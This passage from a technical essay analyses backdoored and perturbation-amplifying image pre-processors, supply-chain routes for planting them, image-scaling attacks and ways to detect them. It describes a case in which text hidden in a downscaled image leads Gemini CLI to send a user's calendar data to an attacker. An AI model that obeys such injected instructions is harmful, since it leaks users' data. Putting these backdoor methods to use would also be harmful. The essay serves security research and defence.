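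| VGG19 | 64.42% to 65.32% | 63.36% to 65.42% | 80.72% to 85.90% |
| MobileNetV2 | 64.22% to 65.66% | 62.92% to 65.20% | 74.74% to 75.56% |

No classifier lost more than 1.42 percentage points of clean accuracy, so a customer who tested the denoiser on ordinary pictures would probably notice nothing. An attack succeeds here if the label is wrong, but these classifiers already mislabel between 28% and 37% of ordinary pictures. If the success rate simply counts wrong labels, the trigger raised ResNet50's error rate behind the DPIR denoiser from 28.5% to 72.5%, an increase of 44 percentage points, which is large but well below the 72.5% success rate.

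The researchers also don't report what the trigger does with a denoiser without the backdoor, or with no denoiser at all. This comparison matters because the trigger is large. At 15 grey levels, it is about 15 times the budget in the main ATNet experiment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal patterns changed the labels of most ImageNet pictures at 10 levels, without a pre-processor. The backdoored denoiser does have an advantage over that attack, because it adds such a pattern itself, whereas an ordinary denoiser might remove one. But nothing in the results shows that it lets the attacker use a smaller perturbation, which is the purpose of an amplifying pre-processor. The denoiser replaces one faint pattern with another instead of amplifying it, much as the steganogram decoder turns a hidden code into a different picture.

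### How well it stands up to defences

Jiang and colleagues repeated the attack on adversarially trained classifiers, with a training budget of 4 grey levels. The success rate fell to between 35.91% and 46.18%, and they concluded that adversarial training reduces the attack but can't stop it completely. Adversarial training may have worked better than that. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2.8 points, so ResNet50 would have mislabelled about 31% to 33% of the pictures without any trigger. The attack's success rates on ResNet50 were 35.91% to 38.55%. If these rates count all wrong labels, the trigger accounts for only about 4 to 7 points, and adversarial training removed most of the attack's effect.

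ATNet did far better against such classifiers, removing nearly all of an adversarially trained ResNet18's resistance. This is probably because Hu and colleagues trained ATNet using that classifier, whereas u was a pattern of limited size computed for an ordinary ResNet152. An attacker who expected a robust classifier could compute u for a robust one and make it stronger, though the denoised pictures might then look wrong.

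The backdoor also worked in front of object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. The attack aimed to make the detector report objects that weren't there. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs for this task, it succeeded 68.02% to 87.24% of the time. Adversarial training lowered this to 44.61% to 60.15%.

The other defence tests used the version that returns the picture of a bug:

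- **Fewer grey levels.** Reducing the number of brightness levels in the input hardly affected the backdoor.
- **Compression.** Compressing the input harmed ordinary denoising more than it harmed the attack.
- **Further training.** The researchers trained the backdoored networks for up to 50 more passes on clean pictures, using a tenth as many as in the original training set. The output for triggered pictures still matched the bug with a similarity of at least 0.997.
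- **Blending.** STRIP, a detection method, blends a suspicious picture with many clean ones and checks whether the output stays the same, as it would if a robust trigger were present. It failed because blending destroyed this faint trigger.

Drawing a bug may be a harder behavior to remove from a network than adding a barely visible pattern, so the tests provide little evidence about whether u would survive the same treatment. They also omit several well-known backdoor detectors, such as Neural Cleanse, because those examine classifiers and don't apply directly to a network that outputs pictures.

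### Poisoning a super-resolution network

*BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) attacks super-resolution networks without controlling their training. The attacker only publishes a dataset of small pictures paired with large versions, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. In earlier attacks, the large picture in a poisoned pair was visibly wrong, so anyone looking through the data might have noticed it. *BadSR* instead slightly alters the correct large picture so that a network's internal features for it resemble those of the attacker's target. The similarity between poisoned and original pictures was 0.69, compared with 0.10 for the method of Jiang and colleagues.

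They tested five super-resolution networks in front of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, including a vision transformer. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.4 to 4.3 points. The classifiers misclassified 66.92% to 78.64% of pictures with the trigger. With the same networks in front, they misclassified only 11% to 17% of ordinary pictures, so ordinary mistakes explain much less of this result than of the ImageNet one. In front of object detectors, the attack succeeded 62% to 70% of the time.

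However, these results have a similar gap, because Guo and colleagues don't report how the classifiers did on triggered pictures enlarged by a super-resolution network without a backdoor. The attacker chooses the trigger to make such a network produce as large an error as possible, so the trigger alone might spoil the picture.

Their triggers also resemble adversarial perturbations in that the attacker computes a separate one for each picture, which took about 71 seconds on one graphics processor. ATNet's need for input-specific perturbations therefore doesn't rule out that it is a backdoor.

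### Does one weakness affect the other?

Backdoors and adversarial examples both make a network give the wrong answer, and an attacker can combine them. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, wrote down a single problem that covers both:

min over θ near θ₀ of E[ min over x′ near x of L(θ, x′, t) ].

The attacker may change the weights from θ₀ to θ, as long as the network still behaves normally on other inputs, and may change the input from x to x′, as long as the two look alike. Both changes lower the loss for the wrong label t. If the attacker can change only the input, this is an ordinary adversarial attack, and if they can change only the weights, it is poisoning. If they can change both, but the change to the input and the wrong label must be the same for every picture, it is a backdoor.

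ATNet also fits the formula if θ stands for the weights of the whole pipeline and the attacker may choose only G's weights. It matches none of the three special cases, because both the input and the weights change and each picture gets its own perturbation. Hu and colleagues solve their problem as Pang and colleagues do, by improving the input and the weights in turn.

Pang and colleagues found that changing both the input and the model's weights works better than changing only one. They tested this on photographs of skin lesions, which the model classifies by disease, such as melanoma. They limited the change to the input and the damage to performance on other inputs to a fifth of what a full attack of each type would cause. Changing only the input gave the wrong diagnosis a probability of about 0.25, and changing only the weights gave it about 0.4. Optimising both together gave it more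 than 0.8. On traffic signs, letting the attacker change the input by 5% of what an adversarial attack needs nearly halved the damage to performance on other inputs.

The combined attack also survived adversarial training. After Pang and colleagues retrained the poisoned skin-lesion network on adversarial examples, PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time, even with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. The combined attack still succeeded close to 80% of the time with changes of only 0.001. These results resemble ATNet's on robust classifiers and make it less surprising that such small perturbations can work once an attacker has prepared the network for them. The comparison is loose, though, because Pang and colleagues prepared each network for one chosen input, while ATNet weakens a classifier on nearly every picture.

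Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) asked in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* whether protecting a network from adversarial examples also protects it from backdoors. They added a small sticker to 5% of the training pictures, all from the attacker's target class, and left the labels correct. This attack is weak because a network can learn the class without using the sticker. They then compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same poisoned data.

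| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, ordinary → adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the backdoor much more effective on all three datasets. Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint, fragile patterns, so it learns sturdier ones, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. Their own experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. When the trigger was the removal of blue from a small region, which they class as a fragile feature, adversarial training still raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

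Defences against backdoors had mixed results on adversarially trained networks. Two methods that search the training data for poison did much worse than they did with ordinary training. On ImageNet, one of them found every poisoned picture with ordinary training but only 50.5% with adversarial training. A method that removes backdoors after training did better on the adversarially trained networks, cutting the success rate of a complicated watermark trigger on CIFAR-10 to 1.2%, compared with 39.3% on ordinary networks. Adversarial training may not explain the whole difference in either comparison, because the ordinary networks had learned from falsely labelled poison and the adversarially trained ones from correctly labelled poison.

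This trade-off doesn't carry over directly to pre-processors, because it arises while the classifier learns from poisoned data, and a classifier behind ATNet has learned from clean data. Adversarial training didn't make that classifier noticeably easier to attack through ATNet, but it gave very little protection. A developer who uses adversarial training therefore still has to check where the training data and the pre-processing software come from.

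### The attacks side by side

The table uses the typical form of each attack. "Retraining" means training a new classifier from scratch on clean data while leaving the pre-processor in place.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | What they need at the time of use | Who can exploit it | Effect of retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial attack | Only the input | During use | A perturbation, usually computed for each picture | Anyone who can compute one or transfer it from another model | Little, unless the developer uses adversarial training |
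| Data poisoning | Training data, and through it the classifier's weights | Before or during training | Often nothing | Mainly the poisoner, who chose the errors in advance | Removes it |
| Backdoor in the weights | The classifier's weights, often through its training data | Before delivery | The fixed trigger | Anyone who knows or recovers the trigger | Removes it, though adapting the old weights may not |
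| Backdoored pre-processor | The pre-processor's weights | Before or while someone installs the pre-processor | The trigger, which is usually fixed | Anyone who knows or recovers the trigger | Probably little, since the hidden pattern fooled classifiers that the attacker had not used |
| Amplifying pre-processor | The pre-processor | Before or while someone installs the pre-processor | A very small perturbation, usually computed for each picture | Anyone who can attack the whole pipeline | May weaken it, but the pre-processor still amplifies |

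## What would an attacker need, and what is exposed?

Hu and colleagues describe how ATNet could be used in an automatic monitoring system, where a digital camera takes pictures, an image-processing engine turns the sensor's signals into ordinary images, and a neural network classifies them. The attacker could put ATNet in the image-processing engine or in the software around the classifier. The attacker would also need enough information about the classifier to train ATNet, and a way to later submit pictures whose perturbations reach ATNet intact. The experiments assumed that all these conditions were met.

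### A place in the input path

An attacker may not have to break into a system, because developers can download denoisers and super-resolution networks that strangers have trained. I2I Backdoor relies on developers doing this. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that more than 100 malicious models were found on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and others in early 2025. These files could run malicious code when loaded. They are evidence that attackers use model-sharing sites, but not that anyone has used one to spread a hostile pre-processor.

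A camera is a second place where an attacker could hide ATNet. *Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) lists what a typical camera does to the sensor's raw data: it corrects the colours, fills in missing colour values, removes noise, sharpens the picture and compresses it. In some designs a neural network does several of these jobs, and ATNet could pass for part of it. The attacker would probably need access to the manufacturer's software or its updates.

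Li and Chen's own attack alters the raw data and leaves the camera's processing unchanged. When they could not compute gradients through the processing, they trained a second network to imitate it and used that network's gradients. An attacker who can't inspect a camera could use the same method to plan a perturbation that has to pass through it.

Software packages offer a third route. In late 2022, according to Smith and Ingram, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on a package with the same name, so the installer could fetch the wrong one. The malicious package collected usernames, network addresses and files from the user's home directory and sent them to the attacker. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng,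 2026) also lists the incident, citing a 2022 notice from the PyTorch Foundation. Neither account mentions any effect on a model's predictions, but code that can read a user's files can usually also change how a program prepares its images.

### Runtime extensions

A runtime is the software that executes a network. No runtime supports every kind of chip by itself, so runtime developers let outside packages plug in. For speed, these packages can read and write some of the network's numbers directly in memory.

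Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension of this kind in *(A)iSpy*. In their scenario, a developer installs the extension from a public index to make a network run faster, and it then runs with the developer's ordinary privileges. The attacker knows how the runtime works, because the code is public, but knows nothing in advance about the victim's network or data.

In their main experiment, the researchers attacked training. An accomplice adds a poisoned picture to the training data, containing a trigger with a faint carrier signal on top of it. When the extension detects the carrier, it enlarges that picture's effect on the weights and replays the effect in later training steps. A single poisoned picture made the trigger work more than 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. None of the five malware scanners the researchers tried raised an alarm.

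Rahaman and colleagues call the extension a "gradient amplifier", but it amplifies a training picture's influence, so it damages the classifier's weights. An amplifying pre-processor has to act later, when the trained network is in use. The runtime determines what an extension can access at that point. In TensorRT, which runs trained networks on Nvidia chips, an extension receives only the inputs declared for its own operation. Those inputs would be enough for an amplifying pre-processor if they included the picture.

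The researchers also used their extension to alter the logits of a clean network in use. They therefore showed that an extension can corrupt a system's answers without changing the classifier's weights, though they did not try to amplify perturbations.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of a compromised system with clean weights. The attack targets Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that gradually turn random noise into a picture. The attacker replaces the function that supplies the noise with one that returns noise of their choosing. A malicious package, a tampered software image or a script from a model-sharing site could make this replacement, and the model file would stay identical to the official release.

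When the user typed the prompt that the attacker had anticipated, all three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's picture exactly, with a similarity score of 1.00 over 100 trials. The attacker had much less control with other prompts, which scored between 0.22 and 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for unrelated noise. Inspecting the weights, prompts or pictures may well miss the attack, but comparing the installed software with the official version should reveal the replaced function, so the researchers' description of the attack as "inherently undetectable" is too strong.

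### Knowing enough about the classifier

Training ATNet requires gradients from the target classifier or a similar one. An attacker can often get these, because many developers build on published networks that the attacker can also download. The versions of ATNet trained with ResNet18 also weakened three other classifiers, but all four classifiers had learned the same ten classes from the same pictures. Hu and colleagues didn't test a company's private classifier with its own categories and data, which might have less in common with anything an attacker can download. The steganogram decoder avoids this problem because its design doesn't depend on the classifier.

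The attacker needs gradients again to compute the perturbation for each picture. They know G, because they made it, but they may not have F. Without F, they would have to compute the perturbation for G followed by a stand-in classifier and hope that it also fools G followed by F. The transfer experiments don't cover this case.

The universal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give some reason to expect it to work, because they often transferred between ImageNet classifiers at a size of 10 grey levels. If G has a gain of 10, it could in principle turn a perturbation of one level into a pattern of that size. The attacker would then need the stand-in only to find large patterns that fool classifiers in general, which is easier than finding a tiny perturbation that fits one classifier exactly.

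### Getting the perturbation through

An attacker can easily submit a crafted picture to a system that accepts uploads from the public, such as a photo-moderation service. Attacking a system that receives pictures only from its own camera is much harder, because the attacker would have to change the scene itself, and nobody can paint a road sign accurately to within one grey level in changing light. Kurakin and colleagues showed that some adversarial pictures still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but the published tests of ATNet used only digital pictures.

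Random camera noise can be a small obstacle even when it is larger than the attacker's change to each value. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of two grey levels, and the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by one level. The attacker's perturbation then has an L2 length of about 55 levels (√3,072). If G amplifies exactly that pattern, the attacker's signal along it is about 55 levels, while the noise along it is typically only about 2 levels because most of the random changes cancel.

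Blurring, resizing and compression are more of a problem because they affect neighbouring pixels systematically. In the earlier example of the faint checkerboard, if software halved the picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, the two lighter and two darker pixels in every block would cancel out. The checkerboard would disappear, and a pre-processor placed after the resizing would have nothing to amplify.

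The best patterns for an attacker to amplify are those that natural pictures contain least of, which are mostly fine detail. But JPEG compression and shrinking both tend to discard fine detail. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Inevitable Encounters*, found a similar problem with backdoors, where saving pictures as JPEG files often stopped invisible triggers from working. Rounding to whole grey levels can also erase part of a perturbation as small as ATNet's.

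The attacker could respond by including compression and resizing in ATNet's training, so that G learns to amplify patterns that survive them. These would probably be coarser patterns, which are more common in natural pictures, so the attacker would have to accept a lower gain or more mistakes on clean pictures. The attacker could also place G earlier, such as inside a camera, where it could turn a fine pattern into a coarse one before the picture is compressed, but then the fine pattern would have to come in through the lens.

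The attack is therefore most realistic against a system that accepts digital images and alters them little before they reach G. An online service that takes uncompressed files at the classifier's own resolution would come close to the experimental conditions, but a roadside camera would not.

### Why not just replace the picture?

An attacker who controls the code that pre-processes a classifier's inputs can do much more than amplify perturbations. They could send the classifier a stored picture of a cat regardless of what the camera records, or add a few lines of code that swap in a different picture when they detect a particular mark. Neither method requires training or gradients, and the mark can be large enough to survive compression.

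Smith and Ingram argue similarly that, for AI systems in general, ordinary cyber attacks are often more practical than gradient-based attacks for someone who already has access to the computers. The recent demonstrations support this. DiffusionHijack works by replacing a single function, and an attacker whose extension can change a network's logits has little reason to manipulate its input images.

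ATNet passes tests on clean pictures, whereas a system that labels every picture a cat would fail them immediately. Once installed, ATNet needs no further contact with its maker. One person can plant it and another can use it, perhaps months later, by submitting pictures like any other customer.

These are good replies to the suggestion that the attacker should replace every picture, but not to the hard-coded mark, which has all three advantages. A hard-coded trigger can also stop other people from using the attack, which ATNet cannot do. Arif and colleagues built an example using wrappers, the scripts that prepare a model's inputs and format its outputs. In 15 language and vision-language systems, a hidden branch in the wrapper changed the model's answer only if a marker in the script matched a code in a settings file. The check also requires a secret key, so someone who only copies the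 files cannot activate the branch. The model's weights do not change.

ATNet's on/off switch makes it harder to justify as an attack, because something has to turn it on. If the attacker does this themselves, the implant does need later contact. If code does it automatically, the attacker must be able to install code, and could have installed a simple trigger instead.

ATNet makes more sense for an attacker who can supply weights but not code. For example, a company might accept a denoiser from an outside supplier but run it with its own software, using a file format that can't contain programs. The supplier couldn't add code that looks for a mark, but could still train the denoiser to amplify perturbations, and the company wouldn't find this by reviewing its code.

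I2I Backdoor works under the same restriction and is more convenient for the attacker because its trigger is fixed. However, the trigger was much larger than ATNet's perturbations and worked less well against adversarially trained classifiers. ATNet would be the better choice if the classifier is robust and the submitted picture must be almost identical to the original.

It might also suit a saboteur who wants the system to be fragile and doesn't mind who exploits it. If caught, the saboteur would have a better excuse, because unwanted gains can arise in ordinary training, while a network that inserts a hidden pattern whenever it sees a trigger is hard to explain as an accident. These advantages apply to far fewer attackers than "anyone who can tamper with pre-processing".

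### Ordinary pre-processing is already exploitable

Some attackers don't have to plant anything, because they can exploit a system's existing pre-processing. The image-scaling trick that Quiring and Rieck used to hide poison in training data also works against a finished system. If simple software shrinks a picture from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of 100, the attacker has to change only 1% of the picture's pixels.

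The attacker has to know how the system scales its images, but needs no gradients and no knowledge of the classifier. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) explains that there are few common scaling settings, and that an attacker can work out which one a system uses by sending it test images. As with the steganogram decoder, even a perfectly robust classifier would output the label the attacker chose, but this attack doesn't require anyone to install anything first.

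In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security company Trail of Bits used image scaling to hide text in pictures given to commercial products with language models that accept images. In the main demonstration, a user gives a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. The software shrinks the picture, which makes written instructions appear, and the model follows them by sending the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address.

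The trick relies on how the software calculates each new pixel. One common method, bicubic interpolation, combines 16 neighbouring pixels but gives some of them much more weight than others. Trail of Bits adjusted the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of the picture. When the picture was shrunk, those areas turned red and the letters stayed black, so the text stood out.

Scaling was only one of the weaknesses involved. The calendar data leaked because the tool was set to approve actions through Zapier, a service that connects applications, without asking the user. Trail of Bits also got hidden instructions to work on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture instead of the shrunken one that the model received. Trail of Bits published working examples but no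 success rates, so the attack's reliability is unclear. A related Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the idea to audio conversion and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

### Pictures that turn adversarial on arrival

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, use ordinary pre-processing in a way that looks more like ATNet. They make pictures that a classifier labels correctly at first but gets wrong after scaling and JPEG compression. If P is the honest pre-processing, the aim is

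F(x + δ) = y and F(P(x + δ)) ≠ y.

With G in place of P, these would be ATNet's concealment condition and an untargeted version of its attack condition.

The perturbation combines a coarse pattern that fools the classifier with a fine pattern that counteracts the coarse one. Scaling and compression remove much of the fine pattern, so the coarse one takes effect. The attacker doesn't know the victim's exact settings, so Zou and colleagues trained a network to produce coarse patterns that work across a range of picture sizes and compression levels. They then computed a fine pattern for each picture, which took about 1.6 seconds.

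Before pre-processing, ordinary classifiers labeled about 63% of the pictures correctly on average, and adversarially trained ones about 84%. The pictures evaded a detector of adversarial examples 89.2% of the time, about four times as often as those from other attacks. After pre-processing, the average success rate against robust classifiers reached 96.3%. The fine pattern reduced the attack's success rate only slightly. In one comparison, the average success rate without the pattern was 92.8%, but classifiers gave the correct label before pre-processing only 7.2% of the time.

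The researchers also sent 100 pictures from each of several attacks to image-recognition services run by Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. They counted an attack as successful if the correct label was missing from the service's top five. Their method did better than the six others they tested, although they did not know how the services processed the pictures. If a service does not scale or compress the picture, it stays harmless, but the attacker can process it in advance and submit the result as an ordinary adversarial example.

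The main difference from ATNet is the size of the perturbation. Zou and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 grey levels, about 16 times ATNet's limit on CIFAR-10. A planted network can strengthen a weak pattern, whereas ordinary pre-processing only removes the part of the perturbation that was hiding the rest, so the attacker has to submit a pattern that is already strong enough to fool the classifier.

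Scaling attacks change a few pixels by a large amount and depend on the software discarding most of the others when it shrinks the picture. They don't work if the picture is already at the classifier's resolution. ATNet works on pictures of that size, but the attacker has to get it installed. An attacker would have little reason to do that if the system's scaling were vulnerable.

### When pre-processing gets in the way

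Pre-processing can also make attacks harder. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studies black-box attackers who see only the label that a system returns. They submit many slightly different pictures and use the labels to search for the classifier's decision boundary. A single ordinary pre-processor made the best of these attacks up to seven times less effective if the attacker didn't account for it.

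The researchers' explanation is that most pre-processors ignore some changes to the picture. If the software crops off the edges, for instance, every query that changes only the edges is wasted, and an attacker who knows about the crop can avoid changing them. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a black-box attack that accounts for scaling in this way and exploits weaknesses in the scaling and the classifier together. Most existing defences against scaling attacks were ineffective against it.

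Hu and colleagues tested only attacks that use gradients, so it is unclear in which direction ATNet would shift these results. In the linear model, an outsider who tries random changes would hardly notice the amplifier. A random perturbation of length 1 in a picture with 3,072 values typically contains only about 0.018 units of any one pattern (1/√3,072). With a gain of 40, the pre-processor turns this into about 0.7 units of the harmful pattern, which is less than the length of the original perturbation. A perturbation of the same length along the amplified direction would produce 40 units. More sophisticated black-box attacks use many queries to estimate the direction in which the label changes fastest, and with enough queries an outsider should find the amplified pattern.

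## Can the added weakness be detected or removed?

A developer who distrusts a classifier F can compare its file with the original or search its weights for signs of a backdoor. Neither check reveals an amplifying pre-processor G, because F is unmodified. The weakness comes from G and its interaction with F, so a useful check has to involve G.

Measuring accuracy on ordinary pictures also does little to expose the weakness. ATNet lowered ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.72 percentage points, while Liao and colleagues' benign denoiser lowered an ImageNet classifier's by 0.5 points. With 1,000 test pictures, chance typically shifts a measured accuracy of 95% by about 0.7 points. An inspector would probably take such a small drop for a normal effect of adding a processing step.

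### Attacking the classifier and the pipeline

The most direct test is to run the same white-box attack on F alone and on F∘G and compare the results. Hu and colleagues in effect ran this test on their own network, ATNet. Under ordinary ten-step BIM, ResNet18 had an accuracy of 49.89% on its own and 3.31% behind ATNet. An inspector with access to the whole pipeline could therefore expose ATNet with a public tool, without knowing how it was trained.

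The test can still miss the weakness if the perturbation budget is too large. At 8 grey levels, a strong attack reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about 0% with or without ATNet. An inspector should try several small budgets, or use an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, such as DeepFool. On ResNet18, DeepFool's perturbations had a mean L2 size of 0.660 without ATNet and 0.190 to 0.198 with it, although its success rate hardly changed.

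An attack with too few steps can also hide the difference, because ATNet makes the loss surface rugged. It is safer to run several attacks with many small steps and keep the lowest resulting accuracy.

Some pre-processors make random changes, such as rotating each picture by a different angle, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that this is often unnecessary. Against a defence that rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 90 degrees in either direction, fifty ordinary PGD steps succeeded on every picture, as did ten steps that each averaged five gradients. After adjusting the number and size of the steps, they also broke five published random defences without averaging, with success rates of 96.1%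 to 100%.

If G resizes pictures, L2 budgets for F and F∘G aren't directly comparable. For example, when G shrinks a picture from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224, changing every value by the same amount has an L2 size ten times larger before shrinking than after. The inspector should instead compare F∘G with a system in which a trusted program does the same resizing before F classifies the picture.

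All these versions of the test fail if ATNet is switched off during the inspection, because the pipeline is then simply F and both attacks give the same result. The inspector therefore has to test the system as it runs for users, and even then the attacker may not turn ATNet on until later.

An operator could check for the weakness by saving some of the pictures the live system receives, with the labels it assigns, and later running the pictures through a trusted copy of F. Many adversarial pictures would get different labels, because perturbations made for the pipeline have little effect on F alone. But this check would reveal the weakness only after someone had exploited it.

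### Honest pre-processors can fail the same test

A large drop in robust accuracy does not prove sabotage. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested three networks that others had designed to remove adversarial perturbations: APE-G, NRP and HGD. HGD is the denoiser by Liao and colleagues on which Hu and colleagues based ATNet. Zhou and colleagues placed each network in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and attacked the whole pipeline with PGD on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8 grey levels.

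| Pre-processor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% |
| APE-G | 82.54% | 27.35% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% |

All three slightly improved clean accuracy but made the classifier much easier to attack. HGD was meant as a defense, but it removed more than four fifths of the classifier's robust accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the added weakness. Developers had trained the pre-processing networks on perturbations computed for the classifier alone, so the networks never learned to handle perturbations aimed at the pre-processor and classifier together. The pre-processors were also vulnerable themselves. In one comparison, the perturbed pictures differed from the originals by 7.51 on average, measured as the sum of the absolute changes. After a denoising network processed them, the difference was 18.68, about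 2.5 times as large.

A denoiser trained without malicious intent can therefore behave rather like an amplifying pre-processor. But the two sets of experiments used very different perturbation budgets. With ATNet, changes of about one grey level were enough to break an adversarially trained ResNet18, while Zhou and colleagues allowed changes of up to eight. They don't report how their denoisers performed at one grey level. A collapse in accuracy at such a small budget would be more suspicious, especially if the inspector trained a denoiser of the same design and it did not cause the same collapse. This would still not establish intent, but an operator has reason to replace a fragile pre-processor whether or not the weakness is deliberate.

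The same experiments show why an inspector should run more than one attack. With HGD in front of another robust classifier, accuracy was 13.84% under PGD and 17.36% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

A pre-processor that fails to protect a classifier does not necessarily make it more vulnerable. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, September 2026) examines six simple filters, including blurring, JPEG compression and resizing, with depthwise-separable networks. These networks, common in phones and cameras, save computation by filtering each channel of an image separately before mixing the channels. The researchers computed one-step FGSM perturbations for each classifier alone, then counted how often a filter restored the correct label.

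The best filter restored 52.23% of labels for ResNet50, a conventional network, and 25.99% for MobileNetV2, a depthwise-separable one. For EfficientNetB0, also depthwise-separable, no filter restored more than 0.6%. The filters lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean pictures by 8.2 to 44.8 percentage points.

These figures show that the filters failed to repair the damage. They don't show that the filters made the classifiers easier to attack, because the researchers didn't attack the filter and classifier together. The evidence is also limited to 500 pictures and one kind of attack. EfficientNetB0's results need particular caution because its internal scaling of the input distorted the study's measures of picture quality.

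### Comparing two labels for the same picture

Mukta and colleagues suggest using filters to detect attacks. The system would classify each picture with and without the filter and reject it if the two sets of probabilities differed by more than a threshold. Their data don't show that this would work. The filters disturbed many clean pictures, which would cause false alarms, and the researchers did not report how much the probabilities changed for perturbed pictures.

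The idea suits ATNet much better, because Hu and colleagues designed their perturbations to have no effect without it. A system could compare F(x) with F(G(x)) and reject the picture if the labels differ. F alone was right on 94.89% of perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures and the pipeline on 3.31%, so the labels must have differed on at least 91.58%. On clean pictures, their error rates were 5.00% and 5.72%, so the labels can have differed on at most 10.72%, and probably on far fewer.

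An attacker who knew about the check would need a perturbation that gave the same wrong label on both routes. That perturbation would have to fool F even without ATNet, so ATNet would no longer give the attacker an advantage. The attacker could still disrupt the system by submitting pictures that it rejects.

This check has not been run as a defence, and it works only if F can classify pictures without G. If F can do so just as well, the operator has little reason to keep G. The comparison is more useful as an inspection, or in a system where G improves ordinary results but the operator does not fully trust it.

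### A test with random noise

An inspector can also examine G without running F. The test adds faint random noise η to a picture and measures how much G enlarges it:

‖G(x + η) − G(x)‖₂ / ‖η‖₂.

A pre-processor that returns its input unchanged scores 1, while one that averages each 3 × 3 block of pixels scores about 0.33 because the random changes partly cancel.

Consider a linear G that multiplies 32 perpendicular directions by 40 and leaves the other 3,040 directions of a CIFAR-10 picture unchanged. Random noise is spread evenly over all the directions, so the root-mean-square score is

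√((3,040 × 1² + 32 × 40²) / 3,072) ≈ 4.2.

A harmless filter should not score this high, so the test would detect this G. But the score greatly understates the danger, because an attacker can use a direction with a gain of 40. If G amplified only one direction, the score would be 1.23, and if it also blurred the picture, the score could be below 1. The inspector therefore has to compare the result with what the filter should do, rather than with a fixed limit.

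The numbers come from Tanay and colleagues' attack on a network's first layer, although only the largest of the attack's 32 gains was 40. Their steganogram decoder should be easier to detect, because its largest gain, 450, would alone raise the score to about 8.

A better search looks for the direction G amplifies most instead of measuring the average amplification. It starts with random noise, measures how G's output changes, and sends that change back through G's gradients to get the next perturbation. In a linear G, each round multiplies the part of the perturbation along an amplified direction by the square of that direction's gain, or 1,600 for a gain of 40. That part starts at about 1.8% of the noise and is about 29 times as large as the rest after one round. If G is linear, as the steganogram decoder is, standard matrix software can compute all its gains exactly.

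ATNet is not linear, so these methods would measure its gain only near the images tested and at the noise level used. The search for the worst direction might still work, because one-step attacks on ATNet succeeded using only the gradient at the clean image. This suggests some of the amplification is already present there.

The plain noise test is easier for G to pass. Suppose a trained G amplifies a pattern only when a picture contains more of it than natural pictures do, and the attacker reaches that level with a perturbation of length 0.05. Random noic noise has only about 1/√3,072 of its length along the pattern, so it would need a length of about 2.8, which is a standard deviation of 13 grey levels per value. With fainter noise, G would look harmless. An attacker could also train G to ignore random noise by adding noisy pictures to the identity loss.

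Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, showed that ordinary classifiers already behave this way. They trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and found the smallest adversarial perturbation they could for each picture. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations per picture, up to a set multiple of the adversarial perturbation's size. The table gives the share of vulnerable test pictures that the network misclassified under at least one of the 2,000 perturbations.

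| Largest random perturbation, relative to the adversarial one | Vulnerable pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

Sutton and colleagues proved that, for a picture near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise pushes it across shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Their experiments measured label changes, which are harder to trigger than the changes in G's output that the noise test measures. But the experiments still show that a system's response to noise can be a poor guide to its response to an attacker.

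### Smoothing the whole pipeline

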